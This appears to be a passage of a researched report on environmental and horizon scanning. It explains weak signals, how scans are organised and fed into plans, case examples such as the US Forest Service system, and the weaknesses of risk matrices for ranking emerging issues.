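# Environmental scanning: how organisations look for emerging issues, and how far the results can serve as forecasts

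## What is environmental scanning, and how does it differ from forecasting?

Environmental scanning means finding out what is changing outside an organisation and using that knowledge to plan what the organisation will do. Companies, universities, government departments and health services all do it. The "environment" is everything outside the organisation that could affect it, including customers, laws, prices, inventions and the natural environment.

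The usual starting point is Francis Aguilar's 1967 study of how managers gather information. *Environmental scanning as information seeking and organizational learning* (Choo, 2001) draws on it to define scanning as the "acquisition and use of information" about events, trends and relationships in the external environment that management would find it helpful to know about when planning.

Acquisition, in this definition, includes both coming across information by chance and searching for it, so a conversation over lunch counts, as does a formal market research programme. Aguilar sorted this range into four types of scanning. The information must also be used, so a folder of cuttings that no planner opens would not qualify. The definition covers single events, trends that continue over time, and "relationships". Choo does not explain this last term, but it plausibly includes ties between outside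 bodies, such as a regulator and an industry, and links between one change and another. The word "external" excludes reviews of an organisation's own strengths and weaknesses. Scanning is meant to help with planning, and the definition does not require the scanner to state what will happen.

Definitions differ on how organised scanning has to be. *Environmental Scanning*, a chapter for university planners from the early 1990s, gives a stricter version of Aguilar's definition, in which scanning is the systematic collection of external information to make its flow less random and to warn managers early. The choice of definition affects how many organisations count as scanning. Almost every organisation scans by Choo's definition, but when researchers surveyed 991 two-year American colleges in 1991, only 40 per cent of those that replied reported any form of scanning, and about a third of that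 group scanned continuously.

### The layers of the environment

Scanners cannot search everything outside their organisation, so they divide it into parts. The chapter for university planners uses three layers taken from the management scholars Liam Fahey and V. K. Narayanan (1986). The example of a state university shows how the layers differ.

The task environment is the university's customers in a broad sense: students and their parents, people who might apply, employers who hire graduates, and political leaders. It differs between institutions, so a community college twenty miles away will share only some of these people. The industry environment includes all organisations of the same kind. A change there, such as a new law on student aid or a fall in public confidence in higher education, affects every university at once. The macroenvironment is the wider society. A recession there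 cuts the state's tax income and then its budget, which reduces the university's grant.

Scanners usually divide the macroenvironment using a checklist called STEEP, for social, technological, economic, environmental and political. For the same university, a change in the share of Black men who apply to college would go under social, and the spread of CD-ROMs in teaching, which was news at the time, under technological. The recession would go under economic, and a student-aid bill before the legislature under political. Research on solar and wind power could go under environmental because it might lower the university's energy bill, though it could equally go under technological.

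Covering every STEEP heading matters more than filing each item under exactly the right one. People tend to read the same few newspapers and trade journals, and a scanning team can see from an empty heading where it has not looked. The checklist also helps the team notice indirect effects, since many changes affect a university only through their effects on other things.

### From weak signal to common knowledge

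Interest in early signs of change grew out of a failure of planning. In the 1970s a group of oil-producing countries cut output to put political pressure on richer ones. The embargo surprised even experts who had expected oil prices to rise, according to van Veen and Ortt (2021) in *Unifying weak signals definitions to improve construct understanding*. Ansoff (1975), in *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals*, found this especially troubling because most of the firms that the oil crisis caught out had modern forecasting and planning systems. Commentators had blamed a lack of such systems for the surprises that had overtaken companies since the early 1950s.

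Igor Ansoff, one of the founders of strategic management, concluded that firms should act on "weak signals", meaning early information too incomplete to support a full plan. In his view, a firm that waits for solid information will face one crisis after another, but a firm that accepts vague information cannot plan in detail. He therefore proposed that firms expand their response as they learn more. They would watch first, then take inexpensive steps that keep options open, and commit large sums only when the signal is strong. He described five levels of knowledge. At the first, managers merely sense that something is unsettled. At the next three, they learn in turn where the threat or opportunity comes from, what shape it has, and how they could respond. They can forecast what their responses would achieve only at the fifth level, so forecasting comes at the end of Ansoff's scale, while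 weak signals belong near the beginning. *Preparation not prediction* (2026), a recent account of his career, likewise presents readiness to detect and respond to change as his main concern, ahead of predicting it.

Researchers have never agreed on what "weak signal" means. Holopainen and Toivonen argue in *Weak signals* that Ansoff's concept lacked an accurate definition from the start. Van Veen and Ortt collected 152 papers on the subject and found that 68 of them described what a weak signal is, with the most common description appearing only five times. They broke the 68 descriptions into keywords, grouped the keywords statistically and built a single definition from the groups. Under that definition, a signal is weak when it is "distant to the perceiver's frame of reference".

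This puts the weakness partly in the observer, which seems right. The same news can therefore be a strong signal to one organisation and a weak one to another. Van Veen and Ortt give the example of the internet in the 1980s, which was plain to the people building it and new to nearly everyone else. For most purposes, it is enough to define a weak signal more simply as an early, incomplete and ambiguous sign of a possible change.

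The first publication to use the word "microplastic" appeared in 2004. Marine scientists could read it as a clear result, but for a maker of face scrubs containing tiny plastic beads it would have been a weak signal at most, because it came from a distant field and had no obvious relevance to cosmetics.

The publication was the signal, and the emerging issue was the spread of plastic particles through the environment. An emerging issue is a development that few people yet recognise but that could become important. In 2009 a panel of conservation specialists included microplastics in a list of fifteen such issues, all new and little known at the time.

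A trend is a change already under way whose direction people can observe. Microplastics became a trend as measurements accumulated. The review *Twenty years of microplastic pollution research* describes particles throughout the natural environment, in food and drink, and in the human body. By then the subject was common knowledge and governments had passed laws. Food Packaging Forum's *Science article summarizes learnings from 20 years of microplastic research* notes that many countries have banned microbeads in cosmetics and that in 2023 the European Union banned microplastics intentionally added to products. A cosmetics firm that first learned of the issue from the EU ban would have missed almost two decades of possible warning.

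That account makes the process look tidier than it would have seemed at the time. In *Contextualising weak signals*, Ahlqvist and Uotila (2020) object to picturing a signal as an embryo that grows in a straight line into a full trend, because this leaves out the context and the position of whoever is looking. Their objection applies here, because the 2004 publication is easy to recognise as the first sign now, but someone scanning at the time would have found it among many other papers, most of which led to nothing comparable.

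A wild card is an event that people judge improbable but that would have a very large effect. There were none in the microplastics story, but an example in the same field might be the sudden discovery that one common plastic causes a fatal disease, followed within weeks by a worldwide halt to its production. Wild cards are events, unlike weak signals, which are signs. *What is a weak signal*, from the Finnish innovation fund Sitra, points out that a sudden event may have given off weak signals beforehand.

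### Forecasting as a separate step

Fahey and Narayanan treat scanning as one of the four activities that make up external analysis. An organisation scans to find changes, monitors the ones that look important, forecasts where they are heading, and assesses what they would mean for the organisation. Planners then combine the result with a review of the organisation's mission and capacities. The table applies the four steps to the university and its CD-ROMs, with invented details.

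| Step | What people do | What they produce | At the university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | Look widely for signs of change | A list of signs and possible issues | A note that some colleges have begun to teach with CD-ROMs |
| Monitor | Follow a chosen issue through indicators | A record of how the issue has moved | A yearly count of such courses at twenty similar universities |
| Forecast | Estimate where the change is heading | A statement about the future | "A 30 per cent chance that a fifth of those universities' courses will use CD-ROMs by autumn 1997" |
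| Assess | Work out the consequences | A judgement of the impact | An estimate of the cost of equipment and staff training |

The note in the first row gives a reason to pay attention but no date, quantity or probability, so it would still have been accurate if CD-ROMs had vanished the following year. The forecast in the third row could prove inaccurate. Someone could count the courses in autumn 1997 and, over many such forecasts, check whether events the university gave a 30 per cent chance happened about three times in ten.

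Fahey and Narayanan's third step is looser than this, since it requires only the future direction of a change, and much planning work goes no further. But a direction without a date is hard to check, so it is more useful to define a forecast strictly, as a statement that a defined event will happen by a given date, or that a quantity will take a given value, preferably with a probability. Hulme (2024) gives a good example in *Trouble on the horizon*, a review of methods for anticipating invasive species: whether foot and mouth disease will establish itself in New Zealand's livestock by 31 December 2025. The microplastics review comes close when it says that environmental contamination could double by 2040, which specifies a quantity and a year but not a probability.

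Scanning and forecasting also fail in different ways. A scan fails when it misses something important, or collects so much that nobody can find the important item. A forecast fails when events contradict it, or when its probabilities are badly out of line with what happens. A team can therefore be good at one and poor at the other. For example, an excellent forecaster who works only on questions other people have asked will never notice that one is missing.

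Writers on scanning sometimes draw the contrast more sharply. *Weak Signals for Strategic Intelligence* warns against confusing anticipation with forecasting, and says that a firm in a fast-changing environment needs a radar more than a rear-view mirror. The chapter for university planners similarly criticises traditional long-range planning for assuming that a few present trends would continue at their present rate, which produced a "surprise-free" future. This criticism is sound for extrapolation, but it does not apply to all forecasting. People who put a probability on Hulme's question about foot and mouth disease need not assume that the future will resemble the past. They can take account of a new outbreak abroad or a change in border controls, including news found by scanning.

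In practice, scanning and forecasting inform each other. The university chapter tells scanners to collect experts' forecasts along with other signs of change, and a surprising forecast may lead its readers to go back and scan an area they had neglected. But when a scanning team records an expert's forecast, it has not yet judged how likely that forecast is, and a scan that skips this judgement is a weak basis for prediction.

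### Environmental scanning and horizon scanning

Much of the literature also uses the name "horizon scanning", and the two names have partly separate histories. Military intelligence has long watched for an enemy's preparations, and Ansoff compared military surprise with surprise in business. Corporate planners took up the idea from the 1960s, calling it environmental scanning. Governments and health services followed from the 1990s, and more often called it horizon scanning. In September 1997, for instance, 27 policy makers and researchers from 12 countries met at a European workshop on the early detection of new health technologies.

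Some authors treat environmental scanning and horizon scanning as synonyms. Others reserve environmental scanning for work close to the present. Hulme uses it for probable futures within about five years, and uses horizon scanning for plausible futures that are further off and at the margins of current thinking. Hulme therefore says that several teams who drew up alert lists of invasive species for the United States, Europe and Africa were wrong to call their work horizon scanning. The distinction is hard to maintain, though, and a caption in Hulme's own article uses both names for the same exercise, a ranking of invasive aquatic invertebrates in the Iberian Peninsula.

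Cuhls (2020), in *Horizon Scanning in Foresight*, is concerned less with distance in time than with the difference between scanning and foresight. Cuhls takes a definition from a project for the European Commission, in which horizon scanning is a systematic outlook for early signs of potentially important developments over the short, medium or long term. Foresight is a structured debate about several possible futures. It runs in a cycle of gathering intelligence, making sense of it, selecting priorities and putting them into practice, and horizon scanning belongs mainly to the first stage. Cuhls regards confusing the two as a practical problem, because clients who buy a scan may expect a strategy but receive findings that nobody has yet turned into advice.

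Cuhls's distinction is more useful than a five-year boundary because it separates tasks that produce different things. The same panel may use the same procedure on both sides of a five-year boundary. In this report, "environmental scanning" is therefore the general term, whatever the time span. "Horizon scanning" is a form of environmental scanning that searches systematically for poorly recognised threats and opportunities, usually in the medium to long term. Studies of either can then inform the other, provided the people involved did similar work.

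Hulme counts prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event occurs, as a kind of environmental scanning. That does not fit this usage, because the markets' prices are probabilities for defined events with closing dates, which makes them forecasts.

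## How is a scan carried out and fed into a strategic plan?

The people who run a scan start by deciding what question it should answer, how much of the outside world to search, how far ahead to look and who will use the results. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024), in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, add that the team should settle at this stage which forces drive change in its field and who should take part. They also suggest a short trial, because a question that looks manageable may prove too wide. The US Forest Service, for example, narrowed the subject of its scan from "natural resources and the environment" to forests after some preliminary searching.

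### From reading to record

*Environmental Scanning*, the chapter for university planners, describes the next steps in most detail. The chair of a scanning committee assigns publications to each scanner. The chair first asks what the scanners already read, compares their answers with the committee's list of important sources, and looks for volunteers to cover the rest. Most scanners therefore follow publications they would have read anyway, which makes them more likely to keep scanning. If there are enough scanners, two follow the same source so that one can catch what the other misses.

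No committee can read everything. A 1988–89 guide listed 454 periodicals with a bearing on the future, and the chapter advises choosing a varied selection. Bengston (2013), in *Horizon Scanning for Environmental Foresight*, cites a survey in which 121 futurists ranked human sources as the most useful for finding weak signals. However, the survey recorded the futurists' preferences and did not test which sources had produced the most signals. Bengston also describes the shortcut of reading what other organisations' scanners publish. This works better for national and global trends than for regional ones, and a team that relies on it will mostly find issues that others have already identified.

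When scanners find something that might matter, they write an abstract of no more than half a page. The first sentence should be what the scanner would tell a friend who had only a few minutes to listen. The rest gives the evidence, with figures where possible. Some institutions also ask scanners to state what the change could mean for the institution.

The abstract then goes into a file with enough detail for other people to find and use it. The futurists Gordon and Glenn designed an eight-field template for this. The table shows the template filled in for the university that noticed other colleges teaching with CD-ROMs, again with invented details.

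| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Category | Technological |
| Leading indicator | Number of similar universities with a CD-ROM course in their catalogue |
| Source, and how to get it | Article in a higher-education newspaper; copy in the committee's file |
| Other comments | All the colleges in the article are small and private |
| Significance or possible consequences | Staff may need training, and classrooms new equipment |
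| Current status | A handful of colleges have started |
| Actors | Publishers, software firms, teaching staff |
| Date and name of scanner | 12 March 1993, the library's representative |

The leading indicator is probably the most useful field and the easiest to leave blank. When it is filled in, colleagues know what to count if they later decide to monitor the issue. In a longer template by the futurist Wayne Pethrick, the scanner also rates each hit for impact, plausibility, novelty and timeliness.

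The team files its records under a taxonomy, a set of categories with numbers or keywords. The STEEP headings can form the top level, and the social heading might then divide into education, values and demographics. The database takes a lot of time to maintain and can mislead outsiders about the work. Cuhls, Erdmann and colleagues (2015), in *Models of Horizon Scanning*, compared scanning programmes for the European Commission and reported a warning from Britain about this. Government scanners there had interviewed people, talked privately with users and put a database called Sigma Scan online as an archive. Both the public and the users came to think that Sigma Scan was the whole scan.

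### From records to the plan

The university's planning committee meets from time to time to sort the abstracts and judge which are significant (larger exercises use formal scoring). The planners then write a summary for each STEEP sector, for use in the strategic plan. Everyone else gets a newsletter, which carries only items with implications for the university and may include boxes headed "Wild Speculations" or "Left Field". The newsletter also gives the scanners some recognition for their work.

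The chapter gives much less guidance on what planners should do with the summary. Cuhls and colleagues consider this step crucial. They recommend that someone act as a broker between scanners and users, and that results reach the right person at the right moment in the policy cycle. The advice is sensible, but they drew it from programmes they had chosen because people regarded them as successful. Without failed programmes for comparison, they could not show that having a broker makes a programme more likely to succeed.

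Wintle and colleagues think findings may be more likely to go unused when no decision maker asked for the scan. They also report that the Day Review, an examination of scanning in the British government, recommended scans on specific areas, short reports, and champions among strategic decision makers.

Antarctic researchers went further than most in preparing the results of a scan for use in planning. At a workshop, 75 representatives of the field reduced about 1,000 proposed research questions to 80. A funder would have found it hard to budget from these questions alone, but a second project brought together 60 experts to work out what technology, transport and international cooperation the research would need. It also surveyed researchers on how long the technology would take to develop and what it would cost. According to Wintle and colleagues, national Antarctic programmes have since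 used the results to set goals and guide investment.

### Choosing a type of system

Organisations scan irregularly, periodically or continuously. They carry out an irregular scan in response to a crisis or a sudden need for planning assumptions. It takes the fewest resources, but it may begin only after the trouble has arrived. In a periodic scan, planners update their information at intervals, often before a new planning cycle. A continuous scan needs at least half the working time of one professional and half that of one support person, plus the scanners' own hours. That was too much for most universities when *Environmental Scanning* appeared, and they scanned irregularly or periodically and concentrated on their task environment. Cuhls and colleagues observed that continuous scanning also tends to produce more information than its users can absorb, so an occasional separate study can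 help them get a new overview. A periodic scan may well be enough for an organisation whose surroundings change slowly.

A team must also choose how widely to search. Bengston illustrates the case for breadth with the car, which transformed the use of public land in twentieth-century America and led, among other things, to the creation of protected wilderness areas as a defence against road building. A forester who followed only forestry would have noticed this change late. But a broad search also picks up a large number of unimportant signals, and somebody has to analyse them before they reach a decision maker.

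Narrow scans can lead to a decision more directly than most broad scans do. An Australian system for animal, plant and marine health uses software to collect reports, which registered experts then sort. The system found news that a British oyster farm with a herpes virus had bought used equipment from an infected French farm. Further searching showed that farms closed by the disease were selling their equipment abroad, and the Australian government began to decontaminate all used aquaculture equipment on arrival. Bengston thinks a mix of broad and detailed scanning may be best, with more breadth where an organisation's environment is more uncertain.

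A scanning team also chooses whether to begin with an issue in mind. *On concepts and methods in horizon scanning*, by Amanatidou, Butter and colleagues, describes a European project that tried both approaches. In exploratory scanning, the team collects as many signs of change as it can in a field such as health care. Experts then discard the weak material and group the rest until possible issues emerge. In issue-centred scanning, the team begins with an article or talk that gives a fairly complete account of a future change and its effects. It then looks for further signals that support or weaken that account.

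Amanatidou and colleagues compare exploratory scanning to generating a hypothesis and issue-centred scanning to evaluating one. Exploratory scanning can find something new, but it brings in a lot of material of doubtful quality. Issue-centred scanning is quicker and cheaper, but it depends on someone else having already written about the issue, and its later stages are hard to distinguish from monitoring. The project team treated the two as complementary, which seems right, since a new issue from an exploratory scan still needs checking.

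Finally, someone has to do the work, and there are three common arrangements:

- **Consultants** can start quickly and bring an outside view. The organisation still needs a few people of its own to check that the findings are relevant and get them into the plan. Bengston cites advice to outsource only where a scanner needs no special knowledge of the area.
- **A dedicated team** inside the organisation may have two or three members or several dozen. Its members can give the work their full attention, but they can lose touch with the people who make decisions, and other staff may conclude that the future is somebody else's job.
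- **A core team with a network** of part-time scanners can be as small as one half-time coordinator. It draws on many more points of view than the other two, and its main cost is the effort of managing the network.

Cuhls and colleagues found no programme that had solved the problem of keeping volunteers motivated. Amanatidou and colleagues set up a wiki where experts could describe emerging issues, but most contributors did not want to write new articles about things already described elsewhere, so they sent links instead. The project soon abandoned the wiki. In another European project, volunteers kept submitting topics that the organisers had already dealt with.

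A Romanian group came closest to a method by turning scanning into a game. Every month 17 master's students, playing in pairs, evaluated 17,000 news items. About 2 per cent, or some 340, qualified as weak signals, and the group kept the best 30. The work was laborious, since the students went through more than 500 items for each one on the final list.

### QUEST, from scan to strategy in four stages

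The Quick Environmental Scanning Technique (QUEST), which Nanus published in 1982, continues through to the choice of strategies, whereas most accounts of scanning stop when the results reach the planners. QUEST assumes that senior managers already know a lot about changes outside the organisation but seldom tell one another.

1. **Preparation.** A notebook sets out the main trends and issues in the organisation's field and in the wider world. The material comes from sources that are easy to obtain, such as government and trade publications. Between 10 and 15 executives and managers receive a copy.
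2. **Scanning workshop.** The group spends one day in a structured discussion of issues that could affect the organisation's future.
3. **Scenarios.** The facilitator writes a report that analyses the discussion and describes three to five environments in which the organisation might find itself. Participants receive it a week before they meet again.
4. **Options workshop.** In half a day, the group identifies and ranks strategies for dealing with these environments. Planning teams then develop the ones that rank highest.

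With twelve participants, QUEST takes a total of eighteen days of executives' time, not counting their reading or the facilitator's work. But the people who interpret the information will also act on it, so the organisation needs no separate intermediary. Bengston notes that taking part also wins their support for the results.

QUEST is weaker as a way of searching for new issues. The notebook contains what is already in print, and the discussion adds what a dozen senior people from one organisation know. If none of them has come across a weak signal from a distant field, the workshop is unlikely to uncover it. An organisation could reduce this problem by using material from a continuous scan to fill the notebook.

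### The US Forest Service's system

The U.S. Forest Service set up a scan of that continuous kind in the late 2010s. The agency's *The Forest Futures Horizon Scanning Project* (2019) describes the early phases. A small core team from the agency's Strategic Foresight Group and the University of Houston ran the scan. Because scanning was in nobody's job description, the team relied on volunteers, mainly current and former employees, with Houston students helping at the start.

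The team asked which emerging issues might affect forests, forestry and the Forest Service. To divide up the search, it drew a "domain map" with six main branches: ecosystem, industry, institutions, stewardship, climate and STEEP. It split these into 20 smaller categories and eventually into nearly 100, so new volunteers got a simpler version. The team looked mainly at the United States and took 2030 as its main time horizon. That is surprisingly close for an agency whose strategic plan looks 100 to 150 years ahead, the longest of any US federal agency according to Government Executive's *Federal Foresight Community of Interest Turns Five* (2019). But a nearer horizon makes sense for technology, budgets and elections, which change much faster than forests.

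*Setting Up the Forest Futures Horizon Scanning System*, by Hines, Bengston and colleagues, describes how volunteers record what they find. A volunteer who finds a promising article, blog post or video clicks a browser button to save it to a shared library on Diigo, an online bookmarking service. The volunteer adds a short summary, a sentence or two on what the item could mean for forests, and tags from the domain map. A new use for paper would get the tags "Industry", "Forest Products" and "Paper". Saved items can then be quickly scored for novelty, but the team deletes none of them.

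Scanners also tag each hit with one of three horizons. The first covers the present system as it continues, the second a period of transition, and the third weak signals of long-term change. As the project entered its second year, the library held more than 1,000 hits, with 42 per cent in the first horizon, 38 per cent in the second and 20 per cent in the third. The tags are subjective, but they suggest that people find it much easier to collect news about the present than signs of a different future, even when told to look for those signs.

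Some volunteers skipped the guide and added unsuitable material. Students proposed ideas such as ecosystem management, which were new to them but which foresters had known about for decades. Others added items that had too little to do with forests; an extreme example would be an article on the detection of gravitational waves. In response, the team listed a dozen or so issues that the agency already knew about, including climate change and worsening wildfires, so that scanners could look beyond them. It also asked scanners to explain how each hit might be connected to forests. Self-driving cars qualified because people who can work or rest on the way may accept longer commutes, which would encourage suburbs to spread and break up forests.

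Few forest managers will read through 1,000 bookmarks, so the team also produced blog posts, technical reports, talks and a set of scenarios for 2035. The intended users included the agency's chief, regional foresters and forest planners, as well as state foresters, timber associations and environmental groups outside the agency. In one follow-up exercise, six people identified 155 possible consequences of a single trend that had appeared in several hits, Americans' growing apathy towards the environment. A planner would still need to know which of the 155 deserved attention.

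It is less clear how much the system changed the agency's plans. Hines and colleagues wrote that the challenge ahead was to produce results useful enough to make scanning indispensable. The work continued, for instance with the U.S. Forest Service's *Horizon scanning data for the future of outdoor recreation on public lands*, a dataset on a narrower subject.

### A scan from 2026

Many published scans are smaller, with a panel of experts producing a list by a deadline. A recent example is *A horizon scan of global issues on forests and livelihoods for 2026* (2026), by Kabutey-Ongor and colleagues, which appeared online in February. Researchers from FLARE, a network for the study of forests and the people who depend on them, carried out the scan using their own expertise. The format was compared to a small Delphi study in a message on a mailing list of IUFRO, an international union of forest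 researchers. In the Delphi method, panel members score items anonymously, see the group's results and arguments, and score again.

The scan produced a journal article on a short list of issues, including the possible effects on forests of national elections in Brazil, Peru and Colombia. The article was also meant as an agenda for research, policy and practice. In April, the environmental news service Mongabay covered it for a wider public in *10 forces that could reshape the future of the world's forests* (2026). In its message, IUFRO had described the work as "forecasting" issues for the coming year, with the word in quotation marks, while Mongabay said that the researchers had attempted no firm predictions. Mongabay's description fits a list of issues better.

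Panels can also collect ideas from many people outside their own membership. The organisers of a Forestry England-funded scan of the next 50 years of British forestry contacted more than 7,000 people. According to the Forestry Commission's *Forestry facing the future* (2024), they received 180 suggestions, only about one for every 40 people contacted, and a panel of academics, policy makers and practitioners cut these to 15.

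### How common is scanning?

The best-known figure for how many colleges scan comes from a 1991 survey of 991 two-year colleges. Only 60 per cent replied, and 40 per cent of those, about 240 colleges, said they scanned, most commonly periodically. If the colleges that did not scan were also less likely to reply, the true share was below 40 per cent, and it could have been as low as 24 per cent. A 1990 survey of 134 public research and doctoral universities found that half used scanning in their planning, which may reflect their greater resources.

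*Foresight activities within the EU Agencies Network on Scientific Advice (EU-ANSA) 2019–2024* (Ranieri, Chatzichristou and colleagues, 2025) reports a March 2024 survey of 13 European Union agencies. All 13 did some kind of foresight work, but only two used quantitative forecasting or modelling. Horizon scanning made up 21 per cent of the main approaches they named, which is not the same as the share of agencies that scanned. The agencies all belonged to a group set up to share foresight work, so other public bodies are probably less active.

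The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2019) cited a finding that horizon scanning was the foresight technique US federal agencies used most, often as groundwork for others such as scenario planning. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* draws on 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025 in technology alone, and Fraunhofer ISI's *Scan of scans*, which contributed to it, gathered 64 publicly available ones. Scanning is clearly an established practice in government, but these counts of exercises and techniques do not measure the share of ordinary companies, colleges or public bodies that scan. The 1991 survey tried to measure that share for one kind of college.

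## How are emerging issues ranked by likely impact?

A scan usually produces more issues than an organisation can follow up. The Forest Service, for example, identified 155 consequences of a single trend. Organisations rank issues in two main ways. One is to estimate each issue's probability and the size of its impact, then multiply the estimates or plot them on a grid. The other is to ask a panel of experts to score the issues by the Delphi method, often for novelty as well as impact. Some organisations combine the two by asking a Delphi panel to estimate the probabilities.

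### Probability multiplied by impact

Morrison and Held (1988), in *Developing Environmental Scanning/Forecasting Systems to Augment Community College Planning*, suggest how a college could collect the estimates. A planner interviews the main decision makers, lists the trends and events they mention, and sends the list to staff as a questionnaire. For each event, respondents estimate the probability that it will happen within, say, ten years, and how strongly it would affect the college. The planner then presents the averages and the spread of answers at a four-to-six-hour retreat, where the group discusses why the estimates differ, sometimes because people understood the same item in different ways.

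At a 1988 meeting of Virginia's community colleges, Morrison and Held asked participants to name events that could affect their colleges. They named 13 in a few minutes, from a state order for competency testing to World War III, but the session ended before anyone could estimate the probabilities. Some items would have been hard to estimate anyway. For example, two people who gave different probabilities for a "significant increase in the number of full-time students" might only have disagreed about the meaning of "significant".

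The simplest way to rank issues is to multiply each one's estimated probability by its estimated impact. If the impact is a sum of money, the product is the expected loss, so a 10 per cent chance of losing £1 million counts as £100,000. Few emerging issues have a monetary estimate, so organisations often rate impact on a scale instead. The table shows three invented issues with impacts rated from 0 to 10.

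| Issue | Probability | Impact | Product | Score with five equal bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 9 | 1.35 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| B | 0.65 | 2.5 | 1.63 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| C | 0.35 | 5 | 1.75 | 2 × 3 = 6 |

C has the highest product. Many organisations, though, sort each estimate into a band instead of using exact figures, then place the issue on a grid called a risk matrix, with probability along one side and impact along the other. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) mentions national risk registers, military risk assessments and the World Economic Forum's reports among the places where such grids appear. The last column of the table uses five equal bands on each scale, which puts B first. Probabilities below 0.2 fall in band 1, for example, and those from 0.6 to 0.8 in band 4.

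B gains because multiplying band numbers has the same effect as moving every issue to the top of its bands. B's probability of 0.65 counts as 0.8 and its impact of 2.5 counts as 4, so its product nearly doubles, from 1.63 to 3.2. C's product rises only from 1.75 to 2.4.

A small error in a probability can also change the ranking. If A's probability were 0.20 instead of 0.15, its product would be 1.80 and it would move from last place to first. Few people could estimate the probability of an emerging issue to within five percentage points, so a planner would do better to treat these three as tied.

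Bands concentrate this sensitivity at their boundaries rather than removing it. A probability of 0.20 lies on the boundary between bands 1 and 2. If the rules put it in band 2, A's score doubles from 5 to 10 and A comes first; otherwise, A stays last. Yet an increase from 0.05 to 0.19, which nearly quadruples A's product, does not change its score.

The width of the bands also affects the result. As Sutherland and colleagues explain, the UK's National Risk Register uses five probability bands, each covering likelihoods five times greater than the one below. The fourth runs from 5 to 25 per cent and the fifth covers everything higher, which suits a register of rare disasters. If a planner used these bands for probability and kept the equal bands for impact, A would score 20, C 15 and B 10. The same judgements about the three issues have now put each of them first under at least one method.

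The best precaution is probably to keep the exact estimates, change each one by a plausible amount and check whether the ranking changes. For instance, if issue A had an estimated probability of 0.5, it would still rank first even if the true probability were only 0.3.

### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, noted that little research had tested whether risk matrices improve decisions, and examined their mathematics instead. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10 per cent. A matrix can give very different risks the same rating, which Cox calls "range compression", and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Two people can also give the same risk opposite ratings, because placing an uncertain consequence on the severity scale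 requires judgement.

Cox adds that the ratings are no basis for allocating money. For example, if nothing can be done about A, and a cheap measure would prevent B, the organisation should spend on B whichever ranks higher.

The most serious criticism of risk matrices concerns hazards whose frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so the worse ones tend to be rarer. Cox says a matrix can then be "worse than useless". *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) sets out the example behind this claim, which uses a four-cell matrix. A hazard is high risk if its frequency and severity are both high, low risk if both are low, and medium risk otherwise.

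Suppose that both scales run from 0 to 1, that "high" begins at 0.5, and that every hazard's frequency and severity add up to 0.75. A hazard with frequency 0.6 and severity 0.15 gets a medium rating, and its risk is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. A hazard with frequency 0.4 and severity 0.35 gets a low rating, but its risk is 0.14. Every low-rated hazard has a risk above 0.125, and no medium-rated hazard does. Using the matrix to pick the larger risk from such a pair would therefore always give the wrong answer, whereas picking at random would be right half the time.

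Emerging issues may well come close to this bad case. Negative correlations are quite common, according to Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's paper. Vatanpour and colleagues attribute them partly to risk management, which has made many serious hazards rare. Few people have begun to manage emerging issues, so that explanation does not apply to them, but the way scanners select issues could have the same effect. An issue that was both probable and serious would usually be well known already, so a scan for new issues would leave it out. Scanners also have little reason to record issues that are both improbable and minor. The remaining issues would tend to range from likely and mild to unlikely and severe, as A, B and C do.

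Multiplying the band numbers at all is also a problem, because they show only the order of the bands. The information company Wolters Kluwer compares this to temperature, where 70 degrees is not twice as hot as 35. It found the same mistake in an example matrix from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, whose numbers implied that one combination of likelihood and severity was twice as risky as another.

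### How users of matrices have replied

People who defend matrices mostly accept Cox's mathematics. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, argues that a matrix promotes discussion, keeps a workshop on track and presents complex information concisely, and that the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. Talbot also points out that Cox recommended using matrices with caution rather than abandoning them. These arguments support the workshop more than the ratings, since a group can have the discussion without then sending a decision maker a coloured grid as if it were a ranking. Talbot's claim that matrices provide some consistency is doubtful, because the international risk standard that Vatanpour and colleagues quote lists significant variation between raters as one of the method's limitations.

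Vatanpour and colleagues also tested Cox's worst case on real data, using Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996 for the frequency of twelve infections that people can catch from blood transfusions. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation of −0.81, so the conditions were right for the matrix to fail, but its ratings agreed with the calculated risks. They got a clear reversal only when they added four artificial hazards based on a curve fitted to the data. They did find range compression, with the largest risk in the low category about a thousand times the smallest.

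The researchers concluded that organisations should keep using matrices to inform decisions, but not to determine them. The test is small, and the researchers assigned the severities themselves, so the calculated risks were partly a matter of judgement too. Still, it suggests that a matrix with logarithmic bands can work despite a negative correlation when the hazards are very far apart. A, B and C are close together, as most shortlisted issues probably are.

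In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025), of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, try to repair the design of the risk matrix. They describe a weather service that issues a warning when any category of severity has at least a 10 per cent chance. If a forecaster gives moderate, severe and extreme rain a 9 per cent chance each, the service issues no warning, although the chance of at least moderate rain is 27 per cent. Yet it does issue one if the forecast is 11 per cent for moderate rain and zero for the rest. They propose nested categories, so that the forecaster estimates the chance of "moderate or worse", then "severe or worse", then "extreme".

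A scanning panel could borrow this idea, because an emerging issue may turn out to be anything from a nuisance to a disaster, and a single impact score hides that range. The meteorologists can define moderate rain as more than 100 millimetres in a day, but a panel would first have to agree on an equally clear threshold for, say, damage to a university's reputation.

Sutherland and colleagues ran two randomised online experiments with a total of 2,699 people and found that a matrix did not always convey the same information better than a short text. People understood a matrix with logarithmic bands better when the labels ran 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5, though changing the labels does not make the ratings more accurate.

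*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems and recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods. This seems right where there are good data. The probability of an emerging issue will be partly a guess in either format, but an estimate such as "10 to 30 per cent" at least lets other people see what the guess was. It also avoids some of the distortions caused by the categories themselves. One of these is centring bias, the habit of choosing the middle of a scale, according to a review in the magazine JPT of 30 petroleum-industry papers.

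### How the annual conservation scan works

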